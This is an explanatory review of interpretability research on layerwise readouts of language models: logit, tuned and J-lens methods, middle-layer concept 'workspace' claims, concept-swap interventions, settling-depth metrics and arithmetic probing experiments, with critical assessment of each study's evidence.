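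The switch happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top, so the readout had picked up something that affects the output. But the experiment tests only what kind of answer the model gives, not whether the later layers compare the options. That claim still depends on the lens.

In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the switch too late. On the film reviews, "neutral" ranked among the top two tokens in the middle layers although it was not a permitted answer, and on the exam questions a lower-case letter sometimes replaced a capital. "Neutral" makes more sense as a concept related to judging a review than as a guess at the next token in this task, which fits the second account better.

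### Names and function words

Answers of several tokens showed a different use of depth. Gupta and colleagues asked factual questions, such as where the Statue of Liberty is, and kept the cases that the model answered correctly. For each token of the answer, they recorded the first layer at which it ranked first. These are the averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Token | First layer at rank 1 |
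|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | about 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | about 27 |
| Second token | about 20 |
| Third token | about 12 |

The later tokens are easy to explain, because "City" is likely once the model has written "New York". Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer takes more layers because the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. But tokenisers tend to give frequent words a single token, so longer answers are probably also rarer names, and rarity alone might make them harder to recall. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the first token of a long answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer, although later tokens still tended to appear in earlier layers than the first.

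In ordinary text, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked token around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. At layer 10, the top-ranked token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

Function words such as "the" may seem to settle early only because they are the lens's default guess. A lens that starts with "the" for most texts will also start with it for the texts where "the" turns out to be right. Those cases count as settled at an early layer even if the model had worked nothing out by then, so they don't show that the model settles easy words before hard ones. Seeing "the" in first place after the first layer also gives little reason to expect it to stay there. Gupta and colleagues connect the early function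 words to the initial guessing stage. They found the same order when they measured the layer after which a token stayed at the top, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, since a default that happens to be right never has to change.

### Concepts in the middle layers

The second account comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the readable content of the middle layers as "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token". They call the part of the model that holds it the *J-space*. To find a state's J-space content, they approximate the state as closely as possible with a positively weighted sum of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. The rest, which is most of the state, lies outside the J-space.

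The word "workspace" in the title comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run separately and a small shared store that makes selected information available to all of them.

Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into three bands and give depth as a percentage of the way through the model. They name the bands by analogy with perception and movement.

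| Band | Approximate depth | What the J-lens shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Sensory" | 0% to 38% | Mostly noise |
| "Workspace" | 38% to 92% | Concepts that persist over several tokens |
| "Motor" | 92% to 100% | The token the model is about to write |

The boundaries between the early, middle and last layers were placed using several statistics. One is how often the J-lens's top tokens include the model's next token. This is close to zero in most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle band, and jumps in the last few layers. Another is how often the same word stays in first place from one position to the next. This is near chance in the early layers, highest in the middle, and falls again at the end. Both patterns are what we would expect if the middle layers held concepts and the last layers held the next token, because a topic can stay the same for a whole paragraph while the next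 token changes at every step.

Since these statistics depend on the J-lens, the boundary at 38% could be a by-product of the method. The researchers therefore ran a test without the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two countries' vectors:

blend = (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

They raised α from 0 to 1 and measured how close the hidden state at that position was to the state each country would have produced by itself. The test covered sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences. In the early layers, the state moved gradually from one country's state to the other's as α rose. From about 38% of the way up, it stayed near one of the two and switched abruptly at some value of α. The model seems to change how it handles its input at this depth. The layers below may still contain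 readable concepts, since the R-lens found some there in larger models.

### Counting to five and copying a sentence

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is "Count to five and introspect deeply," and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counts to five. As it counts, the J-lens shows words such as "thoughts", "consciousness" and "claude", and also "halfway" and "done", which follow the progress of the count. In the last few layers, the readout changes to the next token. "Halfway" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it can't be a copied word or a guess at the next token. The example by itself doesn't show that the model uses "halfway" to keep track of the count, though, because the word may just tend to appear when the model counts.

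A second experiment separates silent work from the written text more clearly. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then applied the J-lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". From earlier to later layers, it showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers "edly", the rest of the word being copied. Without any such instruction, the numbers almost never appeared. For calculations like this one, however, merely mentioning the calculation in the prompt had nearly as strong an effect as telling the model to concentrate on it.

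### Changing a silent step

A word in a readout might be a by-product that the model never uses. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside the running model. For the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and let c be the two numbers that say how much of each direction the hidden state contains. The swap exchanges the two numbers and leaves the rest of the state alone:

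h_new = h + V · (swapped c − c)

For example, if c is (3, 0.5), the swap subtracts 2.5 times the "spider" direction and adds 2.5 times the "ant" direction. The researchers applied the change at every token position, and the model's answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

On 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, swapping that step for another produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for an edit to two directions, but 30% to 46% of swaps still failed, depending on the model.

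Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the stack than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers use the concept to find the answer. The researchers compared the two swaps at different depths because the direction for "ant" might overlap with the direction for "6", in which case swapping the concept would just insert the answer. If that overlap were the only reason the concept swap worked, both swaps should work at the same layers.

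The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the state. They built a direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging states from prompts that imply the concept. They then split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space values fixed. The remainder therefore seems to influence the answer mostly by changing what later layers write into the J-space.

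The arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" gives a longer chain, because Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers begin to rise in the J-lens ranking after the first third of the model. The number 21 ranks first at a depth of about 71%, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order by changing the state at one layer at a time, using differences between average states instead of J-lens directions. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at a depth of around 71%, and replacing 42 only at around 79%.

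In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers inserted 63 at different steps of this calculation. Replacing 42 with it made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. The effect depended on which step was replaced, so the later layers must have used the inserted number in the rest of the calculation. This is among the paper's best evidence that the readout can show numbers the model is actually calculating with.

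The lens did not capture the whole calculation. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the J-space. Swapping numbers also failed in a broader experiment, in which the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and asked for related facts. Of the 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, including 42 of the 48 for countries and none of the 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number swaps may have failed because the model handles small whole numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them along different directions from the number words. Either way, if an intermediate result doesn't appear in a J-lens readout, that is weak evidence that the model hasn't computed it.

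### Fluent text without the J-space

If the J-space holds the concepts needed for silent reasoning, removing its content should harm reasoning more than fluent writing. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they did not simply block the output. In the most severe version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while the model's predictions on ordinary text changed far less.

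Each attention layer consists of several heads, which separately move information between positions. In an experiment with a milder disturbance, the researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the middle band that were best at passing on J-space content, and compared this with switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Measure | J-space heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
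| Top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the top next token changed | 5% | 2% |

With the J-space heads off, the rate at which the model reported a concept that the researchers had inserted into its state also fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower it. A large change in the J-space can therefore leave the next token the same at 95% of positions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything readable in the middle layers is a guess at the next token.

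In tests on fourteen kinds of task, removing J-space content left multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment, grammar judgements and finding an answer in a passage almost unaffected. Scores on two-step questions, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with free-form answers, fell well below those of the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5. These results don't divide neatly into reasoning and other tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts as something that does not involve the J-space. But a quiz question can require just one fact, so the TriviaQA result suggests that the form of the answer matters too.

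A model can use information without drawing on the J-space. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When questioned, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages.

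The second example uses text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue it, the model has to track how many characters it has written, and it did break its lines in about the right place. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model said 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

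### What reviewers and the researchers say

Anthropic published three invited commentaries with the paper. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory behind it, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" but also discuss differences between the model and the brain (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). For example, the model's architecture has no built-in division between specialised modules and a workspace. They think training produces this division because it is useful for flexible planning. According to the collection (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the two exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the paper's authors, and the paper was still changing, partly in response. Another commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model.

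*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, a much more hostile review from The Intrinsic Perspective, attacks the J-space as an "unfalsifiable" way to track consciousness and argues that none of the paper's controls address this problem. That objection is about consciousness. The swap experiments test predictions about the model's answers, and those predictions can fail, as they did for numbers.

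Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with the brain has limits. They give no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules, and a single forward pass lacks the recurrent loops that sustain a workspace in the brain. They also don't know what determines whether a concept enters the J-space.

The researchers acknowledge that they set the boundary between the middle and final bands after looking at the data, and that they have no principled definition of the difference between a concept the model is using and a word it is about to output. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band as well. At some positions, nobody can make sense of the top-ranked words, and the researchers have not systematically measured how often this happens. They also cannot predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space. Anthropic writes that the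 lens "only approximately captures" the model's true workspace. For now, the lens is better at suggesting what a model may be working on than at proving it, and a striking word in a readout needs supporting evidence from an intervention.

### Different lenses find different things

Both accounts can be true of the same state, because the tuned lens was built to find guesses at the next token, while the J-lens was built to find concepts the model might mention at some point.

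The two lenses differ on a rhyming couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night,". At the end of this line, the J-lens shows "fight", the word Sonnet 4.5 will use to end the second line. The tuned lens shows white space, because a line break comes next. Both readouts are correct. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate words across the rhyme prompts and one other set, where the next token at the tested position was only a line break or a full stop.

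The couplet also shows that a plan for a later word can affect the choice of the next one. When the researchers replaced the concept "fight" with "light", the model wrote "the morning light" instead of "the coming fight", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. A complete description of the middle layers would therefore have to include both the plan and the next-token prediction.

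The two accounts agree about the last few layers, where all three lenses converge on the next token. They differ most about the earliest layers, where Gupta and colleagues see a statistical guess and Gurnee and colleagues see a readout that mostly reflects the lens's own constant. Some of the disagreement could come from the models, which are very different. Gupta and colleagues used open models of up to 8 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2024, while the J-space experiments used Claude models from 2025 and 2026.

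The two accounts may be harder to tell apart in a written solution, because the result of a step is often also the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space content did much less damage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They interpret this to mean that a model that writes down its intermediate results no longer has to hold them in the J-space. Gupta and colleagues did not test reasoning models, leaving them to future work.

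## What does a layer-by-layer picture of a reasoning trace show?

Researchers usually present layerwise readouts of a longer text as a grid, with tokens along one axis and layers along the other, so each cell stands for one hidden state. In the usual form, as Lincroft and colleagues describe it, each cell contains the top-ranked token and is coloured by the token's probability, its rank, or the entropy of the distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Some grids omit the token and show only the value. Others follow a few chosen tokens, as *The Hard Decision Layer* does with the answer letters of multiple-choice questions.

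### Reading the grid

Some grids label each column with the token the model has just read, while others use the token it is about to write, and the two are easy to confuse. In "8 + 5 = 13", the model predicts "13" at the position of "=", so the first kind of grid puts this prediction above "=" and the second puts it above "13".

Each column of the grid shows one prediction at each layer, from bottom to top, and each row shows the same layer's predictions at successive tokens. Attention can't use later tokens, so information in the grid moves only upwards and to the right.

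### One answer from gpt-oss-120b

Chen and colleagues printed a grid for a short text that gpt-oss-120b wrote at its high reasoning setting while answering a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The text begins "A and B = 8 + 5 = 13", repeats "13" in a box, names "(D) 13" as the correct choice and ends with "(D)" in a box. Each column is labelled with the token the model is about to write. Each cell's colour shows how far the logit lens's distribution at one layer is from the distribution after layer 36, and the cells contain no words.

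For function words and parts of the answer template, such as "and", "is" and "boxed", the intermediate predictions were often close to the final distribution at fairly shallow layers. For tokens after "+" and "=", and for the answer tokens "13" and "(D)", they became close only in deeper layers. Once the model had written "13", the number appeared in earlier layers when it was repeated.

Chen and colleagues interpret late convergence as a sign that the model is thinking harder about a token. In a plain-language summary for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, they write that the model "makes up its mind on the ground floor" for easy words but keeps revising up to the top layers for difficult ones.

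The example fits this interpretation but doesn't test it. The text ends with the marker that closes the model's whole response, so it appears to be the finished answer that follows the reasoning trace. The model had probably already written "13" in the trace. If so, it could have copied even the first "13" in the picture, and the late convergence doesn't show that it was adding 8 and 5 there. nostalgebraist's "plasma" example showed that a word can rise late even when it already appears in the input. The later occurrences of "13" are also easier to predict because they follow an opening box or the letter of the chosen option.

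The early convergence of function words is somewhat better evidence here than in Gupta and colleagues' work, because the logit lens is less likely than their tuned lens to output "and" or "is" by default.

### Settling depth

To get one number per token from such a grid, Chen and colleagues measure each layer's distance from the final distribution with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a model with L layers, the distance at layer *l* is

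D_l = H((p_L + p_l) / 2) − ½ H(p_L) − ½ H(p_l)

where p_l is the distribution at layer *l*, p_L is the final one, and H(p) = −Σ p(v) · log p(v) is the entropy. Chen and colleagues chose this measure because it treats the two distributions alike and can't grow without limit. It is zero when they are identical and largest when they have no tokens in common.

The *settling depth* c is the first layer at which the smallest distance so far is no greater than a threshold g:

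c = first *l* for which min(D_1, …, D_l) ≤ g

Chen and colleagues set g to 0.5. They call a token a deep-thinking token if it settles in the last layers, starting at 0.85 of the model's depth, rounded up. In a 36-layer model, these are layers 31 to 36. They call the share of such tokens in a text its deep-thinking ratio and compare this ratio with accuracy.

Here is an invented model with ten layers, in which layers 9 and 10 count as late:

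| Token | D_1 | D_2 | D_3 | D_4 | D_5 | D_6 | D_7 | D_8 | D_9 | D_10 | Settling depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 | 3 |
| "13" | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0 | 9 |
| "so" | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0 | 2 |

Only the token "13" settles late, so the deep-thinking ratio is one third. The token "So" comes within the threshold at layer 2, moves back outside it for six layers, and returns at layer 9. It still counts as settled at layer 2 because the measure uses the smallest distance so far, which stays at 0.46.

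Chen and colleagues say they use the running minimum "to enforce a strict notion of settling", but it doesn't change the result, because the running minimum first reaches g at the same layer as the distance itself. Settling depth therefore measures when a prediction first comes close to the final one, not when it stops changing. If the distance had to stay within the threshold from then on, "so" would settle at layer 9, and the ratio would double to two thirds.

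### What a threshold of 0.5 requires

The meaning of the 0.5 threshold depends on the base of the logarithm. Chen and colleagues don't state the base, but it is almost certainly 2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, as *Beyond Entropy* (2026) notes, which is 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 with natural ones. The colour scale in the gpt-oss-120b picture runs to 1, and a drawing that explains the method includes distances as high as 0.96. Chen and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.75. With natural logarithms, every token would have met that threshold at layer 1, so the deep-thinking ratio would always have been zero.

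In base 2, the threshold is fairly lenient. Suppose the final layer gives "13" all of the probability. An earlier layer is then 0.5 away if it gives "13" about 29%, however it divides the rest. A layer that gives "8" 60% and "13" 30% would therefore count as settled on "13", even though it ranks "8" first. With natural logarithms, 12% on "13" would be enough.

The formula in the paper also leaves out the final normalisation, and the paper doesn't link to code that would show whether the experiments did too. Leaving it out affects a distance more than a ranking. Suppose "13" scores 14 points higher than each of the other 201,087 tokens in gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary. Softmax then gives "13" a probability of 86%, which is only 0.08 away from a final prediction that is certain of "13", so the state looks settled. If a missing normalisation step halved all the scores, "13" would still rank first,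 but its probability would fall to 0.5% and the distance would rise to 0.98, close to the maximum.

Chen and colleagues also describe the late layers inconsistently. They define them as starting at 0.85 of the depth, but their pseudocode uses 1 − 0.85, which would start the band at layer 6 of 36. They write that lowering the fraction narrows the band, which is true of the pseudocode but not of the definition. Anyone trying to reproduce their numbers has to guess which version they used.

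### A stricter rule

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied the logit lens with the final normalisation to six open models. The pictures cover the first 60 tokens that gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B wrote in response to a prompt about machine learning. Each cell shows the probability of the top token. A red square marks the layer where the token settles, which Hu defines as the layer from which the top token stays the same through the last layer.

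By this rule, more than half the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers in five of the six models Hu tested. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20b, on nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. Chen and colleagues report deep-thinking ratios of 13.9% and 19.0% for two sample solutions by gpt-oss-120b. The figures aren't directly comparable because the models, texts and late bands all differ, but the difference in rules alone would make Hu's shares higher. For example, the state with "8" at 60% and "13" at 30% counts as settled under Chen and colleagues' rule but not under Hu's.

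Hu prompted the models with ordinary prose topics, not mathematics problems, and left out the chat format they were trained on. The models always chose the most likely next token, which can lead to repetition. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens out of 2,048, so its low share of late tokens may not apply to normal writing.

Hu also found that the logit lens's distribution first spread out with depth and then narrowed. Most of the narrowing happened around the middle layers, before the top token became final. This order resembles Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, where the permitted answers became the top-ranked tokens before the model chose between them.

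### Grids that print the words

The gpt-oss-120b heatmap shows how far each layer's prediction is from the final one, but not which tokens the intermediate layers predict. A cell at distance 0.9 from a final "13" would have the same colour whether its top token was "8", "+" or a fragment of an unrelated word. The heatmap therefore can't show that early layers hold local symbols and later layers the algebra. It also can't distinguish a layer that hasn't reached the prediction from one that stores it in a form the logit lens can't read. Chen and colleagues offer it as a motivating example, and it covers a single short text.

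Printing the words gives a much more specific picture, though a messier one. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, present a viewer for such grids and print one for the open model Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. The text is a question about a fact, not a worked solution: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". These are the J-lens's top tokens at several layers, with each column labelled by the token the model has just read:

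| Layer | "containing" | "Dallas" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | "the" | "," | "Austin" |
| 32 | "Arizona" | "Texas" | "Austin" |
| 29 | "Arizona" | "Texas" | "Dallas" |
| 25 | "Arizona" | "Dallas" | "Texas" |
| 24 | "Arizona" | "Dallas" | "Washington" |
| 23 | "Florida" | "Dallas" | "Illinois" |
| 20 | "Maryland" | "Dallas" | "city" |

In the last column, the layers up to 13 show mostly blanks and markup. "Federal" and "capitol" come next, and then "Illinois" and "city" alternate up to layer 23. "Texas" ranks first only at layer 25, "Dallas" ranks first for the next five layers, and "Austin" ranks first from layer 31 onwards. This column shows a chain from city to state to capital only if the reader ignores "Illinois", "Washington" and the return of "Dallas". The cells above "containing" show random states because "Dallas" comes later in the text.

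Looking only at the top token also misses some of the lens's other predictions. At "Dallas", the city's own name ranks first up to layer 27, but "Texas" is among the top five from layer 6.

A grid also doesn't show which of the readable words the model uses. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state with another at the city token in layer 21, the model named the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. At the last token, where the state is just as readable, the swap worked in at most 8% of pairs.

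For arithmetic, the closest thing to such a grid comes from Lu and colleagues, who printed the logit lens's top five tokens for the looped model Huginn. In the first round, three of the four core layers show only spaces, tabs and formatting marks such as "###", and the fourth shows unrelated words. By round 8, digits such as "3" and "5" are common in the first three core layers, mixed with fragments such as "TV" and "gre". Huginn was answering without written working, so these tokens don't come from a reasoning trace. We also can't tell from single digits whether the model is copying an input, holding an intermediate result or guessing at a likely answer.

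### Just before "Wait"

Reasoning models often write a word like "Wait" and then check or change what they have written. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens, including the final normalisation, at the position where the model is about to write "Wait". They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers) and Qwen3-4B-Thinking (36 layers). On 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the first model wrote "Wait" 535 times and the second 1,553 times. For each layer, the researchers averaged each token's probability over all these positions.

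They divide most of the stack into three stages, numbering the layers from 0:

| Stage | DeepSeek model | Qwen model | Words in the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Latent-control" | 8–15 | 11–22 | "detailed", "extensive", "concise", "shorter" |
| "Semantic-pivot" | 16–21 | 23–27 | "but", "however", "so", "therefore" |
| "Behavior-overt" | 22–27 | 28–35 | "Wait", "Hmm" |

Du and colleagues obtained the words for the first stage by giving the model each problem twice, once asking for detailed reasoning and once for concise reasoning. They subtracted one hidden state from the other at the end of the prompt, averaged the differences and applied the lens to the result. This gave words such as "detailed" or "concise", depending on the order of subtraction. The words for the second and third stages come instead from the positions before "Wait", where connecting words dominate first and "Wait" enters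 the top 20 only at layer 21 in the DeepSeek model and layer 26 in the Qwen model.

Connecting words such as "But" or "So" in the middle layers are reasonable early guesses at the next token, because they could often stand where the model writes "Wait". This part of the result fits guess-then-refine well. It gives little support to the idea that layers progress from local symbols to algebra, since the words that rise in the middle layers concern how the text will continue, not the mathematics. That may be because "Wait" usually comes between two steps, not inside one.

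Du and colleagues then tested whether the first stage influences the later ones. They added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt, or added the averaged difference directly to the hidden states in the latent-control layers:

h_new = h + α · d

where d is the direction from concise to detailed and α sets the strength. With a positive α, words such as "but" gained probability relative to words such as "so" in the middle stage, and "Wait" became more likely in the last stage. A negative α had the opposite effect, and the two prompts shifted the probabilities in the same way. Changing the latent-control layers also controlled the length of the reasoning more reliably than changing other groups of layers, although very large values of α made the text break down. The DeepSeek model showed the same pattern at 371 positions before "Hmm" and at 731 positions before "Wait" in answers to medical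 questions.

These experiments show that the direction from concise to detailed affects how likely the model is to write "Wait". Du and colleagues also describe a causal chain through all three stages, but they intervened only on the prompt and the first stage. Those interventions could have made both "but" and "Wait" more likely without one leading to the other. To test the middle link, they would have to change the connecting words in the middle layers and see whether the likelihood of "Wait" changes.

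The boundaries between stages also depend partly on how Du and colleagues built their word lists. They took the connecting words from the 50 highest-ranked tokens at the layer where such words were most prominent, so they were bound to score well around that layer. "Wait" and "But" count as both turning words and reflection words. The researchers report this overlap separately and find that it explains much of why turning words stay high in the last layers. They looked only at positions where "Wait" came next. The same connecting words might appear in the middle layers at the start of almost any sentence.

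### Do two candidate paths survive?

A ranking with several likely tokens might suggest that the model is following several lines of reasoning at once. Experiments on *Soft Thinking* test a version of this idea by feeding the model an average of many tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the vector of one chosen token. The model could then, in principle, continue from all of them.

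Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on competition mathematics problems with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They chose points where the two most likely tokens would lead to very different continuations, and mixed 60% of the first token's vector with 40% of the second's. They ran the model three times, once with the mixture and once with each token alone, and applied the logit lens at every layer. To see how much of each path was present in the mixed run, they counted how many of the top five tokens from each single-token run were also in its top ten.

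The overlap rose for both tokens over the first two or three layers. The overlap with the first token then climbed until all five of its top tokens were present, while the overlap with the second fell, though not to zero. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining overlap to tokens that the two paths share. In ordinary Soft Thinking steps, the model's output distribution for the next token was nearly identical to the one it gave for the top token alone, and often almost as different as possible from the one for the second token.

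The early rise for both tokens is harder to interpret than what follows, because readouts from the first layers are unreliable and some of the overlap could come from tokens the lens ranks highly for almost any input. The later layers are better evidence that the model ends up treating a 60/40 mixture much like its larger part.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) reached a similar conclusion with QwQ-32B on 500 mathematics problems. They applied the logit lens at five layers, every 50 tokens. The entropy of the readouts was nearly the same with Soft Thinking as with ordinary tokens. It was high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the end. When they replaced single mixtures with their most likely token, the hidden states barely changed. The average cosine similarity between the original and new states was 0.996, where 1 means the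 same direction.

This second test was easier to pass because the mixtures held little information that could be lost. Their weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96/4 split, compared with 0.67 nats for the 60/40 mixtures that Wu and colleagues built.

In both studies, the researchers fed a mixture into the first layer, a kind of input QwQ-32B wasn't trained on. The results don't rule out that a model given ordinary tokens keeps several candidates for the next token in its middle layers. But a high-entropy readout isn't good evidence of competing solutions. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked at the tokens behind such readouts, the alternatives were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks. They found signs of several reasoning steps held at once only in small models trained from scratch to reason with vectors instead of words.

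## Do early layers carry symbols and later layers the calculation?

A common summary of layerwise readouts is that early layers carry local symbols, such as the numbers and signs in a formula, while deeper layers work out the result. The gpt-oss-120b heatmap can't show whether this is true because its cells contain no words. Short arithmetic problems are a better test because researchers know the intermediate values of a correct calculation and can look for each one at every layer.

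The idea predates today's reasoning models. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on tasks such as finding the third smallest of 16 numbers and examined its attention at the last token. The lower layers attended to the few candidate numbers and the upper layers to the answer. Before this extra training, GPT-2 got none of the problems right and its attention showed little of the pattern. Training on one narrow task can therefore produce the order described in the summary, but general models need to be tested separately.

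### A strong and a weak calculator

Baeumel and colleagues ran that test on GPT-NeoX-20B and on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. They used four sets of 500 problems. The small problems contained only numbers up to 99, and the large ones went up to 520. The two models differ enormously in accuracy:

| Model | Small additions | Large additions | Small subtractions | Large subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
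| GPT-NeoX-20B | 97% | 79% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-2 XL | 8% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

On large additions, the logit lens showed the following in the 44 layers of GPT-NeoX-20B:

| Readable content | Read after | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of any kind | MLP | From about 9 |
| An input number, ranked first | Attention | About 21 on average |
| The plus sign | Attention | 37 |
| The correct result | MLP | Rising from 35 to 40, first only at 44 |

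The numbers that appeared from layer 9 were mostly far from the correct result, so Baeumel and colleagues take them as a sign that the model had recognised a numerical task. On small additions, the result appeared as early as layer 26 and ranked first from around layers 32 to 34, so how deep in the model the calculation happens varies with the size of the numbers.

This sequence fits the summary, except that the plus sign appears late. The model needs information about the operator before it can begin to form a sum at layer 35. To explain this, a second experiment ran a problem such as 78 + 62 but replaced the output of one attention layer, at the last position, with its output for 78 − 62. At layer 14, the replacement lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. Information about the operator had therefore reached the last position over twenty layers before "+" topped the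 readout, which shows that content can arrive long before the lens can read it.

Another gap is that in 64% of cases, only one of the two input numbers ever ranked first, although the model needs both. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model works like a function, taking the number that ranked first as its argument and gradually turning the other into the result. But the lens may also have missed the second number. They looked for further evidence in problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48. GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12% of these, and in 62% of them no more than one input number ranked first. That fits their suggestion, but it is weak evidence about how the model reaches correct answers, because it failed on nearly all of these problems.

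In GPT-2 XL, numbers appeared in the readouts from the first layers, before the model could have identified the task. The top-ranked number moved closer to the correct result in the middle and later layers, then moved away. The readouts after attention and after the MLP were similar, whereas in GPT-NeoX-20B attention brought in the inputs and the MLPs produced the result. Baeumel and colleagues think this division of work between attention and MLPs is crucial for arithmetic. Two models are too few to establish that, especially as they also differ in size and training data.

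### Running totals in a chain of additions

A longer sum has intermediate results of its own. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, asked whether a model keeps a running total while it reads. In "13 + 24 + 41 =", for example, the hidden state at the second plus sign might already contain 37. They studied Qwen-72B, an 80-layer model from Alibaba, and trained probes on the states at the plus and equals signs. In the simplest version, a probe had to choose among ten possible totals, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. These are the highest accuracies in each group of layers:

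| Position | Numbers added so far | First ten layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second plus sign | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| Third plus sign | 3 | 92% | 99% |
| Fourth plus sign | 4 | 92% | 74% |
| Fifth plus sign | 5 | 87% | 62% |
| Equals sign | 6 | 75% | 37% |

After about layer 10, accuracy fell to almost zero and then rose again. Chen, Hu and colleagues concluded that the first ten layers evaluate the formula regardless of the task, and that later layers evaluate it again, taking the rest of the prompt into account.

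To test this, they put an instruction before the formula: "Ignore the following formula and answer with apple." The best accuracies stayed the same in the first ten layers but dropped considerably in the later ones. We would expect this if the early layers respond only to the formula and the later ones respond to the requested task. The result is also a problem for the summary, because the early layers appear to contain sums as well as symbols.

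However, a probe might do some of the adding itself. If a state contains 13 and 24 separately, a probe with a hidden layer could learn to output 37. Chen, Hu and colleagues repeated the test with a much smaller probe and with one that had no hidden layer. Up to about layer 50, both were only a little less accurate than the original probe. This makes it less likely that the probe does the adding in the early layers, but doesn't rule it out.

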